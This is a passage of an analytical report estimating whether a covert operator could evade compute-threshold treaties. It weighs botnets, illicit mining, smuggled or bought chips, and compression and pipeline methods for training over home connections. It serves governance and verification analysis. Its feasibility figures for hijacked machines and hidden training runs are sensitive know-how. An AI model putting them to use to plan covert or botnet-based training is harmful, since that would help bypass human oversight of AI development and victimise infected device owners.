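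Steam users generally play games, so their computers are much better than average. Valve reported 132 million monthly users for 2021, while Microsoft counts about 1.4 billion active Windows devices. If two-thirds of Steam users have a suitable card and hardly anyone else does, about 6% of Windows computers are useful for training. This is a rough estimate that combines figures from different years. The share would be higher in a botnet that spread mainly among gamers, and lower in one that spread through offices or survived mostly on old machines. Anything from 2% to 20% seems possible. Applying the Steam survey directly to a botnet would give 67%, eleven times the central estimate.

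At 6% and 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s per card, the average infected PC contributes a peak speed of 1.8 × 10^12 FLOP/s. The table uses this average for PCs and the guess of 5 × 10^10 FLOP/s for household devices. It covers the botnets described above and Qakbot, whose operators infected more than 700,000 computers before a multinational operation in 2023, according to Eurojust's *Malware network that infected more than 700.000 victims* (2023).

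| Botnet | Devices | Kind of device | Peak speed (FLOP/s) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BADBOX 2.0 | 10 million | Uncertified Android devices | 5 × 10^17 | 500 |
| The four botnets of March 2026 | 3 million | Mostly recorders, cameras, routers | at most 1.5 × 10^17 | at most 150 |
| NetNut | 2 million | Smart TVs, streaming boxes and others | 10^17 | 100 |
| XCPE | 1.3 million | TV boxes | 6.5 × 10^16 | 65 |
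| 911 S5 | 2 million (assumed) | Windows PCs | 3.6 × 10^18 | 3,600 |
| Sality at its peak | 1 million | Windows PCs | 1.8 × 10^18 | 1,800 |
| Qakbot | 700,000 | Windows PCs | 1.3 × 10^18 | 1,300 |
| Sality at takedown | 15,000 | Windows PCs | 2.7 × 10^16 | 27 |

The PC rows assume 2025 graphics cards. The machines in these botnets were mostly older and slower, so the table shows what a botnet of the same size could do now.

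These are peak speeds, and the useful speeds are much lower. With 30% utilisation and 30% availability, as in the reference fleet, a botnet the size of Qakbot would take 102 days to reach 10^24 FLOP and 2.8 years to reach 10^25. One the size of 911 S5 would take 36 days to reach 10^24 and just under a year to reach 10^25. Sality, as the authorities found it, would have needed 13 years to reach even 10^24. These times don't include the losses from training in separate places.

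The reference fleet of 100,000 gaming computers looks optimistic. If 6% of the PCs in a botnet have a suitable card, gathering that many would take a botnet of about 1.7 million PCs. If those cards are typical mid-range ones, matching the fleet's speed would take 5.6 million PCs, nearly three times the assumed size of the 911 S5 botnet.

A successful botnet operator could also buy chips. The administrator of 911 S5 allegedly received about $99 million between 2018 and July 2022 by selling access to hijacked IP addresses. That sum would buy about 3,200 H100s at the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 each. Under ideal conditions, those chips could reach 10^25 FLOP in less than 100 days. The botnet's own computers would have taken more than three times as long and been far harder to use.

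### Illicit cryptocurrency mining

Criminals already steal computing power on a large scale to mine cryptocurrency, which means doing many calculations to earn newly created coins. This theft is the nearest precedent for illicit training, since the criminals use hijacked processors whose owners pay for the electricity.

In January 2018, the security company Proofpoint described the mining botnet Smominru, which had infected more than 526,000 Windows machines, most of which Proofpoint believed were servers. In 2019, Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil studied a decade of mining malware and estimated that criminals had mined more than 4% of the circulating supply of Monero, their preferred cryptocurrency. Hundreds of thousands of hijacked processors can therefore run demanding calculations for months without many of their owners ever noticing.

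Illicit Monero mining is weak evidence of how many graphics cards an operator could gather. Monero's design allows ordinary processors to compete with specialised hardware, which is a large part of its appeal to someone who hijacks whatever machines are available. Mining is also much easier to distribute than training. Each machine guesses numbers independently, needs little memory and sends back a few bytes when it succeeds. If half the machines disappear, the operator loses only half the income. In a training run, every machine has to keep receiving large updates that depend on the work of the others.

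*Towards Crowdsourced Training of Large Neural Networks using Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts* (Ryabinin and Gusev, 2020) proposed a way for volunteers to train large models on thousands of home computers. Its closing statement on possible harms warned that an attacker could use a hacked machine's computing power for training without the owner noticing, much as botnets already did to mine cryptocurrency. It added that hackers could also take over a legitimate volunteer project without having to infect any machines themselves.

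Ryabinin and Gusev tested their prototype with small models on a handful of graphics processors, some in different cloud regions, and never ran it on anything like a botnet. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) later demonstrated, in the laboratory, malware that used hijacked graphics processors to run an existing language model, but not to train one.

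### Volunteers and paid contributors

Projects that openly request computing power can offer participants a cause or payment and ask them to leave their machines on. The computing power these projects have gathered is therefore a rough upper bound on what an operator who has to stay hidden could gather.

Ryabinin and Gusev put the speed of Folding@home, the largest volunteer project, at about 1.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s in January 2019. Its speed peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s in the spring of 2020, about 16 times as high, after it began coronavirus research and many people stuck at home joined. An ordinary AI project could hardly count on such enthusiasm. Ryabinin and Gusev noted that volunteers prefer a project against a pandemic to one about soil science.

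Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) multiplies the peak speed by 100 days to get about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly the scale of GPT-4. This estimate assumes that the network stays at its peak for the whole period, and it does not discount for utilisation or distributed efficiency. With 30% utilisation and a distributed efficiency of 0.5, which is near the middle of the range in Rahman's simulations, the total falls to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. That would exceed the ceiling in the MIRI treaty but fall short of the European threshold by a factor of three.

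Newer hardware would make up for most of this. Each of Folding@home's 280,000 graphics processors contributed less than 10^13 FLOP/s. The same number of today's mid-range cards would have a peak speed of 8.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s, and with the same two discounts they would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 92 days. That still assumes every card runs continuously.

Epoch's second comparison is with Bitcoin, whose network of mining machines and supporting infrastructure it values at about $30 billion. That sum would pay for an AI data centre of about one gigawatt, which could train a model with about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. The Bitcoin machines could not do this, because their chips can perform only the calculation that Bitcoin requires. The comparison shows how much money a decentralised network can attract when it pays its participants well. But Bitcoin took more than fifteen years to reach that value and grew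 entirely in public, and a secret operator could not advertise a reward to strangers.

The two bounds are also not directly comparable. The figure of 3 × 10^27 is consistent with Epoch's estimate for one of the largest real data centres, which assumes 30% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, whereas the Folding@home figure uses raw speed. If both were calculated on the same basis, the gap between them would be wider than the nominal factor of 150.

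Networks for lawful AI training are smaller than either. The largest active one that Epoch found in December 2025 was Templar, run by the company Covenant AI, with an effective speed of 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s. This happens to equal the useful speed of the reference fleet, but Templar uses data-centre chips whose owners connect them willingly.

### Chips that someone buys, diverts or smuggles

An operator with enough money can avoid the weaknesses of home computers by acquiring AI chips. Epoch put the world's stock at about 15.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, counting Nvidia's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. If the stock has since doubled or tripled, in line with recent years, it is now between 31 and 47 million.

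A covert run would need very few chips, even compared with the older, lower figure. The prices in the table are for the chips, at about $31,000 each.

| Threshold (FLOP) | H100s for a 100-day run | Share of the December 2025 stock | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 305 | 0.002% | $9.5 million |
| 10^25 | 3,050 | 0.02% | $95 million |
| 10^26 | 30,500 | 0.2% | $950 million |

A covert operator could not get most of the world's AI chips, because they are in large data centres whose owners need them. No single site has much of the total, though. Epoch estimates that Anthropic's site at New Carlisle, among the largest, has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, less than 2% of the world's stock. Epoch also thinks a significant fraction of the world's chips could be idle for long periods, but that a distributed project could obtain only some of them.

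Smuggling gives some idea of how many chips can be diverted illegally. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and a black market has developed in response. Grunewald and Fist, in a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If they were all H100s, 140,000 chips would have a combined peak speed of 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP/s. That is about 39 times the estimate for a botnet the size of 911 S5, and smuggled chips can run all day at higher utilisation.

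The low end of the range would be enough for a 10^25 FLOP run if one operator had all the chips. But smuggled chips go to many buyers, who mostly want to use them in ordinary data centres. Individual smuggling networks are smaller, but one that US prosecutors described in December 2025 had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100s and H200s. At $31,000 each, that would be about 5,000 chips.

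Export smuggling is an imperfect guide to what would happen under a treaty like MIRI's. Today's smugglers need to deceive a seller or a customs officer only once, and a chip is fairly safe once it arrives. Under the treaty, governments would track where chips went, and the operator would have to hide them from inspectors throughout the training run. But any chips that had disappeared into small companies and private hands before the treaty would be available to a violator from the first day.

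Under the laws of 2026, buyers in countries not subject to export restrictions can order the chips and don't need to smuggle them.

Someone with money who wants to avoid AI chips could also buy gaming cards. Nvidia's RTX 4090, which launched at $1,600, has a 16-bit peak of about 1.65 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so a dollar buys roughly three times as much speed as it does with an H100. At 30% utilisation and 95% availability, about 24,600 of these cards would reach 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. They would have cost $39 million at the launch price, excluding the computers to put them in. Such a fleet would be much faster than a botnet of the same size because every card is fast and stays switched on. But each card has only 24 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 for an H100, and buying tens of thousands of them would itself be conspicuous.

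### Whether distributed training is catching up

Epoch found that the scale of distributed training over the internet has grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or roughly 20-fold a year, while the computation in frontier training runs recently grew about fivefold a year. The largest distributed pre-training runs by the end of 2025 were for an 8-billion-parameter model by Pluralis Research, a 40-billion-parameter model by Nous Research, and INTELLECT-1. They used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of what Epoch estimates for the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4.

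If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year, and Epoch calculates that distributed runs would catch up after five and a half years, in mid-2031. The date depends heavily on how fast distributed runs grow. If they grew tenfold a year, closing a thousandfold gap would take ten years, and if they grew fivefold, the gap would never close.

Epoch doubts that the trend will last long enough, mainly because it sees no obvious way for small companies to assemble frontier-scale computing power over the internet. The companies that could afford it have little reason to try, since they can build data centres that do the same work more efficiently. Epoch expects existing techniques to keep bandwidth manageable, though they also make the resulting model somewhat worse.

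Epoch concludes from comparisons with Folding@home and Bitcoin that distributed runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger than they were in 2025, and that their rapid growth could last another three to six years. That duration seems too long. At 20-fold growth a year, runs would become 50 times larger in 1.3 years and 5,000 times larger in 2.8, reaching even the highest estimate well before 2031. The 50-fold lower bound is even less reliable, because Folding@home's peak was less than three times Templar's effective speed.

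The limited supply of chips is another reason to doubt that the two lines will meet. If the compute used in frontier runs grew fivefold a year for five and a half years, it would reach about 4 × 10^30 FLOP per run. Doing that much in 100 days at 40% utilisation would take more than a billion H100-equivalents, over 70 times the world's stock in December 2025. A distributed project would have to gather that many chips from scattered owners while frontier companies were trying to buy the same ones.

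There is little evidence yet from 2026 on whether growth has slowed. In March, Covenant AI reported that it had trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens, and called it the largest run of its kind. By the rule of thumb, this is 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times INTELLECT-1's total about sixteen months earlier. That is growth of nearly fivefold a year, about the same as at the frontier. Two runs are too few to establish a new trend, and a single large project could bring growth back to its earlier rate.

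Distributed training could cross a fixed compute threshold without ever reaching the frontier. The largest lawful distributed runs of 2025 were already within a factor of two of the 10^24 FLOP that the MIRI treaty would ban, and a 17-fold increase would take them past the European threshold. A covert operator could use much of the software behind these runs, because it is public, but would find it much harder to replace the volunteers and paid contributors who supplied the chips.

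## Exchanging updates over ordinary internet connections

Chips at separate sites can train one model only if they keep exchanging updates to it. Inside a data centre, each exchange takes seconds at most. Over home internet, it can take far longer than the computation between exchanges, and an operator who used ordinary methods would never finish training a large model.

### Why replicas need so much bandwidth

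In ordinary data parallelism, each replica of the model processes its share of a batch of text and calculates a gradient, a list with one number per parameter showing how to change that parameter to reduce the model's errors. The replicas average their gradients and all make the same change, so they stay identical. Each gradient is as large as the model, and the replicas exchange gradients at every training step.

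Epoch AI works through the example of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, on connections of 60 megabits per second (Mbps), a typical home upload speed. At 32 bits per number, sending a gradient and receiving the average takes:

2 × 671 × 10^9 × 32 bits ÷ (60 × 10^6 bits per second) ≈ 716,000 seconds, or about 8 days

DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, or about 235,000 steps. At eight days per step, the exchanges alone would take about 5,000 years. Adding computers would not help, because each would still have to send and receive a full gradient. To keep each exchange within ten minutes over the same connections, the operator could train a model of at most about 600 million parameters.

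An operator can exchange updates less often, send fewer bits each time, or let the chips keep training during the exchange. Nearly all of the savings so far come from the first two methods.

### Exchanging less often

DiLoCo (short for Distributed Low-Communication), which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023, is the basis of most current methods. One round goes as follows:

1. All replicas start from the same parameters.
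2. Each replica trains on its own data for a fixed number of local steps, usually between 30 and 500.
3. It compares its new parameters with the old ones to get its total change over the round.
4. The replicas exchange these changes and average them.
5. Each replica applies the average to the old parameters, with some extra push in the direction of earlier rounds (momentum). The next round starts from the result.

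The update is still as large as the model, but the replicas send it only once per round. With 500 local steps per round, the model in Epoch's example would need about 470 exchanges instead of 235,000, and the time required would fall from 5,000 years to about 11.

Researchers usually judge the damage to a model by its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) reports that DiLoCo matches ordinary training on this measure with up to eight replicas, but that few researchers have tested how well models trained this way perform tasks after fine-tuning.

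During a long round, the replicas drift apart and their changes combine less well. In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) trained 178-million-parameter models with eight replicas and found that raising the number of local steps per round from 30 to 240 increased the loss by 2%. Larger models seem to tolerate long rounds better, according to *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* by Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025).

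Long rounds alone are not enough, though. Charles and colleagues simulated training a 671-billion-parameter model with 300 local steps per round and found that it would need 1.7 gigabits per second (Gbps) for computation to fill even half of the training time. They assumed a fast cluster that completes a step in 20 seconds. Slower hardware needs less bandwidth because each round takes longer, while the amount of data exchanged stays the same.

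### Sending fewer bits

The simplest way to shrink an update is to round its numbers. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 used 8 bits per number instead of 32. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) used 4 bits and found no sign of worse results.

Leaving most of the numbers out of each update saves much more data. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called SparseLoCo, in which each replica keeps a record of changes it has not yet sent. At the end of a round, the replica adds its latest changes to the record, sends the largest entries and removes them. The remaining entries stay in the record for later rounds, shrinking by 5% each round.

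Suppose a parameter changes by 0.2 every round and the replica sends only entries above 0.5. The record for this parameter grows to 0.2, then 0.39, then 0.57, so the replica sends it in the third round. The replica therefore eventually sends small but steady changes, while changes that keep reversing direction mostly cancel out.

When Sarfi and colleagues sent about 3% of the entries, picking the largest gave a loss of 2.70, while picking at random gave 2.98. Two bits per value were enough, but with one bit the loss rose to 4.79.

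They also compared SparseLoCo with ordinary data parallelism on the same 512-million-parameter model and the same 10 billion tokens. Ordinary training needed 2,445 exchanges of about 1 gigabyte each and reached a loss of 2.69. With eight replicas, SparseLoCo reached 2.70 with 163 exchanges of 17 megabytes each, almost 900 times less data in total. DiLoCo sent far more data than SparseLoCo and reached a worse loss of 2.76.

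The training software for Covenant-72B, Covenant AI's 72-billion-parameter model, compressed updates even more heavily. It divided most of the model into blocks of 4,096 parameters and sent 64 changes from each block. Each change took 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position in the block, so a block needed 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction.

The table shows what this means for a model of that size on a 100 Mbps connection.

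| Format of the update | Size | Time to send |
|---|---|---|
| All changes at 32 bits | 288 GB | 6.4 hours |
| All changes at 8 bits, as in INTELLECT-1 | 72 GB | 1.6 hours |
| All changes at 4 bits, as in Streaming DiLoCo | 36 GB | 48 minutes |
| 64 changes in every 4,096 at 2 bits, as in Covenant-72B | 2 GB | 2.6 minutes |

For the 671-billion-parameter model at 60 Mbps, combining 500 local steps with 146-fold compression would cut the total exchange time from 11 years to 27 days. This estimate is optimistic, because Sarfi and colleagues found that replicas need to send a larger share of their changes when rounds are longer.

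It also assumes that a replica receives no more than it sends. In Covenant-72B's scheme, every replica downloads the compressed updates of all the others. With 20 replicas this is 19 × 2 GB, which takes about 50 minutes at 100 Mbps, while sending its own update takes less than three. Having a server average the updates first would not help much, because each replica picks different entries, so the average has many more entries than any single update. Downloading a full average at 4 bits per entry takes 48 minutes regardless of the number of replicas. Beyond about 20 replicas, downloading the full average is the better option unless the operator can compress the average again without harming the model.

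### Training during the exchange

Douillard and colleagues also wanted to stop chips from waiting. Their method, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments of a few layers each and exchanges them at different times. With two fragments and rounds of 100 steps, the replicas exchange one fragment at steps 100 and 200 and the other at steps 150 and 250. The replicas keep training during each exchange, and when the fragment's average arrives a few steps later, each replica blends it with its own newer version.

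In simulations of models with 1 to 100 billion parameters, this method needed 1 to 5 Gbps to spend 95% of the time computing, compared with 100 to 300 Gbps for ordinary data parallelism. But even 1 Gbps is ten times the connection speed Rahman assumes for a covert operator. The training experiments used only two replicas.

Overlapping hides only a little waiting time and doesn't reduce the amount of data. The recommended maximum is five steps, because the model gets worse if the average arrives later. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) therefore finds almost no benefit on slow connections. The technique is also fragile. In the paper's experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, training broke down after about 900 steps when the replicas overlapped the exchange without dividing the model into fragments, and after about 500 with the settings from the Streaming DiLoCo paper.

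More replicas make overlapping riskier. *LACCO* (2026) reports tests on a small model with 16 replicas, in which ordinary DiLoCo reached a loss of 3.143 and Eager DiLoCo, an earlier overlapping method, reached a worse loss of 3.445. LACCO's own method came close to ordinary DiLoCo, at 3.154. An operator who compresses updates heavily and has a decent connection does not need any of these methods, because the replicas already spend little time waiting for updates.

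### INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B

In 2024, the INTELLECT-1 run used DiLoCo to train a 10-billion-parameter model over the internet. At its peak, the run had 14 nodes with eight H100s each. The nodes alternated between about 38 minutes of training (100 local steps) and 8.3 minutes of exchanging updates, so they spent about 82% of the time computing. An 8-bit update for this model is 10 GB, and transferring it in 8.3 minutes requires at least 160 Mbps, which is more than many homes have.

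Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that these connections could have supported a model eight times larger if the nodes had sent only a quarter of the changes, at 4 bits each. The estimate leaves out the data needed to identify which changes were sent, which would use up about half the gain. Covenant-72B has since compressed its updates much further, to 0.22 bits per parameter, compared with 8 for INTELLECT-1.

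The Covenant-72B run is the best test so far of whether these methods work at a scale that matters. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that up to 20 nodes trained at once, with an average of 17, and that each had at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Anyone could join, and the organisers' software checked each contribution before using it. At least 70 participants contributed over the run, which covered 1.1 trillion tokens.

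Each round had 30 local steps, which took 20 minutes, and an exchange, which took 70 seconds on average. The nodes were therefore computing 94.5% of the time, but their utilisation was much lower. A node processed about 11.8 million tokens per round, which by the rule of thumb is 4.2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, or about 24% of its peak speed. That is near the bottom of the 20% to 45% range for data centres, and well below the 40% that Douillard and colleagues consider reasonable. At this pace, the run would have needed about 5,500 rounds and 81 days without interruptions.

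The 70 seconds are hard to reconcile with the connection speeds that Lidin and colleagues give, which are at most 110 Mbps for sending and 500 Mbps for receiving. At those speeds, sending 2 GB would take 143 seconds and receiving the updates of 19 other nodes would take ten minutes, so the nodes would have been computing only about 62% of the time. If the limits were really in megabytes per second, which is eight times as fast, the exchange would take a minute or two. I suspect the units are wrong, in which case the run is weaker evidence about ordinary connections than it seems.

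A node with eight B200s is about 18 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the 16 that the MIRI treaty would allow outside monitored facilities. Twenty of these nodes did almost half of the 10^24 FLOP that the treaty would ban.

In November 2026, the company Core Automation carried out a training run between sites 9,000 miles apart. The distance hardly matters, since a signal covers it through optical fibre in less than a tenth of a second. The sites had a 25 Gbps link, 250 times as fast as a 100 Mbps connection. Even an uncompressed 32-bit update for a 72-billion-parameter model takes only about a minute and a half to send over such a link, so the run is little evidence of what a covert operator could do over home internet.

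#### How good the model is

Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with other distributed models and two trained in data centres, K2 from the open project LLM360 and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. I calculated the averages, and the compute figures come from the rule of thumb.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience 40B | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
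| Training | Internet | Internet | Internet | Data centre | Data centre |
| Compute (FLOP) | 6 × 10^22 | 2.9 × 10^23 | 4.8 × 10^23 | 5.5 × 10^23 | 8.4 × 10^23 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 44.8 | 31.1 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a text) | 70.3 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (resolving ambiguity) | 63.3 | 57.0 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
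| Average of all seven tests | 57.7 | 49.0 | 69.6 | 69.3 | 71.3 |

Covenant-72B performs about as well as K2, which was trained with slightly more computation, and somewhat worse than LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained with nearly twice as much. It is clearly a capable model, but the comparison can't show how much distributed training reduced its quality, because the models also differ in data, tokenizers and training recipes, as Lidin and colleagues acknowledge.

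The differences probably favour Covenant-72B in this comparison. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, while Covenant-72B was trained on a newer, carefully filtered collection of web text, with a final phase on higher-quality data that improved its results on harder tests. If better algorithms and data cut the computation needed threefold each year, a well-run data centre in 2026 should match LLaMA-2-70B with a small fraction of the computation. Covenant-72B used more than half as much as LLaMA-2-70B and still performed slightly worse. Some of that gap in efficiency may be due to distributed training, and some to training methods that were not the best available at the time.

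Nous Research's Consilience used almost five times as much computation as INTELLECT-1 but scored lower on every test. On MMLU, which has four possible answers per question, it did no better than guessing. Its replicas exchanged compressed updates at every step instead of training separately for many steps. The result doesn't prove that this method caused the low scores, but it does show that passing a compute threshold over the internet doesn't guarantee a useful model.

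Directly measuring how distributed training affected Covenant-72B's quality would require training a second copy in a data centre on the same data, which nobody has paid for. The closest substitute is a smaller experiment by Sarfi and colleagues, in which a 2-billion-parameter model reached a loss of 2.34 with ordinary training and 2.36 with SparseLoCo using 16 replicas.

### Why many replicas learn less

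Even with perfect connections, methods like DiLoCo produce a worse model from the same computation as the number of replicas grows. Drift during local steps is one reason, but *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues, 2026) found that it is not the main one. The researchers trained a 178-million-parameter model on 64 replicas with AdamW, the usual optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into changes to the model's weights). The loss rose from 2.880 to 3.208 with 30 local steps, and still rose to 3.157 with a single local step, which leaves no time for drift.

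Most of the damage occurs because each replica converts its gradient into a parameter change before the averaging, whereas ordinary data parallelism averages the gradients first. AdamW divides each gradient by its recent typical size. Suppose the true gradient for some parameter is 1, and one replica's estimate of it has random noise of about 10 because the replica processes only a small share of the batch. Averaging the gradients of 100 replicas reduces the noise to about 1, so the typical size is √(1 + 1) ≈ 1.4 and the change is about 1 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 0.7. A single replica divides by √(1 + 100) ≈ 10, so its change is only 0.1 on average, and averaging the changes from 100 replicas still gives about 0.1.

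A larger learning rate would correct this if every parameter were equally noisy. But with a tenth of the noise, the change falls only from about 1.0 to 0.7, so any single correction will be too strong for some parameters or too weak for others. Belilovsky and colleagues also show that the noise left after averaging tends to concentrate in a few directions. Optimisers that spread this noise more evenly, such as SPlus, combine much better.

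#### The cost with eight replicas

Charles and colleagues measured how the loss depends on the number of replicas and the size of the model. Eight replicas increased the loss by 3.9% for a model of 35 million parameters but by only 1.1% for one of 2.4 billion. When they trained models of 4 and 10 billion parameters, two replicas did slightly better than ordinary training, and four did at most 0.3% worse.

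These small percentages matter because doubling the computation lowers the loss by only about 3% in the experiments described here. Epoch AI concludes from the data of Charles and colleagues that going from one replica to eight is equivalent to cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. The factor depends on the model. By my calculation, it is about 1.4 for the 2.4-billion-parameter model, and the formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to all sizes gives 1.6.

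#### Extrapolating to thousands

To estimate the cost for larger networks, Epoch AI assumes that every further eightfold increase in replicas costs another factor of 1.5:

compute penalty = 1.5^(log₈ of the number of replicas)

For 64 replicas, this gives a penalty of 1.5² = 2.25. For 10,000, it gives 1.5^4.43, or about 6, so a distributed run would need about six times as much computation as a data centre to produce an equally good model. That is a distributed efficiency of about 0.17, near the bottom of the range in Rahman's simulations. The general formula from Charles and colleagues would make the penalty almost 9.

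Epoch AI calls this calculation naive, and it is based on experiments with at most eight replicas. In 2026, researchers tested many more. The table converts their results into compute penalties, using the rule that doubling computation lowers the loss by 3%. Each penalty is relative to the best single-replica training in the same study, and penalties above about 8 are very rough.

| Replicas | Parameters | Epoch's formula | DiLoCo | Best newer method | Study |
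|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.4 billion | 1.5 | 1.4 | not tested | Charles and colleagues |
| 16 | 2 billion | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.2 (SparseLoCo) | Sarfi and colleagues |
| 64 | 512 million | 2.3 | 10 | 3.0 (IsoLoCo) | Horoi and colleagues |
| 96 | 512 million | 2.4 | 26 | 2.4 (SPlus) | Belilovsky and colleagues |
| 128 | 178 million | 2.6 | 43 | 11 (IsoLoCo) | Horoi and colleagues |

Epoch's formula greatly underestimates the penalty for training with the original DiLoCo on more than a few dozen replicas, at least for small models. A 512-million-parameter model trained with AdamW on 96 replicas had a higher loss (2.958) than a 178-million-parameter model trained in the ordinary way (2.880), which took an eighth of the computation. IsoLoCo, which Horoi and colleagues developed, reduces the penalty by evening out the averaged update so that a few directions don't dominate it. SPlus does something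 similar within each replica, and with it the measured penalty at 96 replicas matches Epoch's formula almost exactly.

The table probably exaggerates the penalty for a large model, because the tests with the most replicas used the smallest models. Charles and colleagues and Belilovsky and colleagues both found that the penalty for a given number of replicas is smaller for larger models. The small models were also trained with small batches. With 128 replicas, each replica had only about 4,000 tokens per step, or two passages of text, which makes its gradients very noisy. A run the size of DeepSeek-V3's, with batches of 63 million tokens, could give each of 128 replicas almost half a million tokens. But with 10,000 replicas, each would get only about 6,300.

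Nobody has tested anything close to 10,000 replicas, which is 78 times the largest number in any of these experiments and 1,250 times the number behind Epoch's formula. The true penalty could well be 3 or 30, and new optimisers might change it again within a year.

The uncertainty matters much less for an operator who owns data-centre chips. The 3,050 H100s that could reach 10^25 FLOP in 100 days would make 191 nodes of 16 chips. If each node held one replica, the formula would give a penalty of 2.8, and the number of replicas would be only one and a half times the largest tested. For 10^24 FLOP, about 20 nodes would be enough, as many as Covenant-72B had. A botnet has tens of thousands of machines, but few of them could hold a useful model on their own. Its operator would have to split each replica across many machines (pipeline parallelism). This reduces the number of replicas but makes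 the machines in each group depend on one another at every step.

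## Small memories and unreliable machines

A home computer can have too little memory to help train a model, even if it is fast enough. A graphics card that is ten times slower than another can still do a tenth of the work, but only if it has enough memory to hold its part of the model.

### Memory per parameter

Training a model takes far more memory than running it. In a common setup, each parameter needs 2 bytes for its value and 2 for its gradient. AdamW also keeps a more precise copy of the value and two running averages of past gradients, at 4 bytes each. The total is 16 bytes per parameter, not counting memory for the text being processed. Snewin gives consistent figures for a 7.5-billion-parameter model in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*. One layer takes about 800 MB. AdamW's averages raise that to 2.4 GB, and gradients at the same precision raise it to 3.2 GB, four times the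 size of the layer.

| Hardware | Memory | Parameters it can hold at 16 bytes each | Units needed for 100 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4060 | 8 GB | 0.5 billion | 200 |
| RTX 3060 | 12 GB | 0.75 billion | 134 |
| RTX 4090 | 24 GB | 1.5 billion | 67 |
| H100 | 80 GB | 5 billion | 20 |
| Node of 16 H100s | 1,280 GB | 80 billion | 2 |

Under the common rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, a 100-billion-parameter model is about the right size for a run of 10^24 FLOP. An operator with small clusters of H100s can nearly fit such a model on one node. A botnet operator would need at least 67 of the best gaming cards for each replica, or 200 of the cards that infected computers are more likely to have.

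The operator could avoid splitting the model by training one small enough to fit on a single card. But a model with 1.5 billion parameters would need 111 trillion tokens to reach 10^24 FLOP, more than seven times as many as DeepSeek-V3 was trained on, and would still be weak.

Moving AdamW's data to the computer's ordinary memory helps a little. This leaves 4 bytes per parameter on the graphics card and puts the other 12 in ordinary memory. With an 8 GB card and 16 GB of ordinary memory, the limit rises from 0.5 billion parameters to at most 1.3 billion, since the operating system and the owner's programs need memory too. Moving the parameters themselves off the card is slow for large layers. In *SWARM Parallelism* (2023), Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues tried it with four layers as wide as GPT-3's. The computers needed 190 GB of ordinary memory at peak and took 273 minutes per batch, compared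 with 168 minutes when the researchers split the layers among the machines.

### Splitting a model over the internet

In pipeline parallelism, each device holds a few consecutive layers, called a stage. The first device runs a piece of text through its layers and sends the result, a list of numbers for each token, to the second device, which does the same. The last device compares the model's predictions with the actual text. Gradients then travel back along the chain, and each device uses them to calculate how to change its own parameters. To keep all the devices busy, the operator sends many pieces of text through the chain at once.

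The parameters stay where they are, but the intermediate results are large. In Snewin's example, the 7.5-billion-parameter model has 32 layers, and a passage of about 4,000 tokens produces 67 MB at each boundary between layers. Sending 67 MB takes five seconds at 100 Mbps, so one forward pass through the model takes about three minutes, and the gradients sent back are just as large. A typical gaming card holding one layer would compute for about 0.6 seconds per passage and spend almost 11 seconds sending data.

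Slow connections leave processors idle for less of the time when a model's layers are wider. Doubling the number of values that a layer produces for each token doubles the data a device has to send but increases its computation about fourfold, so there is more time to send the data. Ryabinin and colleagues call this the square-cube law. On 500 Mbps connections, they found that graphics processors were busy 18% of the time with the narrow layers of an early language model, 32% with layers 4,096 values wide, and 82% with GPT-3's layers, which are 12,288 wide. A delay of 100 milliseconds, typical between continents, cut these figures to 3%, 15% and 60%.

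A botnet can hardly use the layers that suit slow connections best, because they need too much memory. A single GPT-3 layer has about 1.8 billion parameters and needs 29 GB for training, so even a computer with a 24 GB card can train one only if it also has plenty of ordinary memory.

#### Compressing the intermediate results

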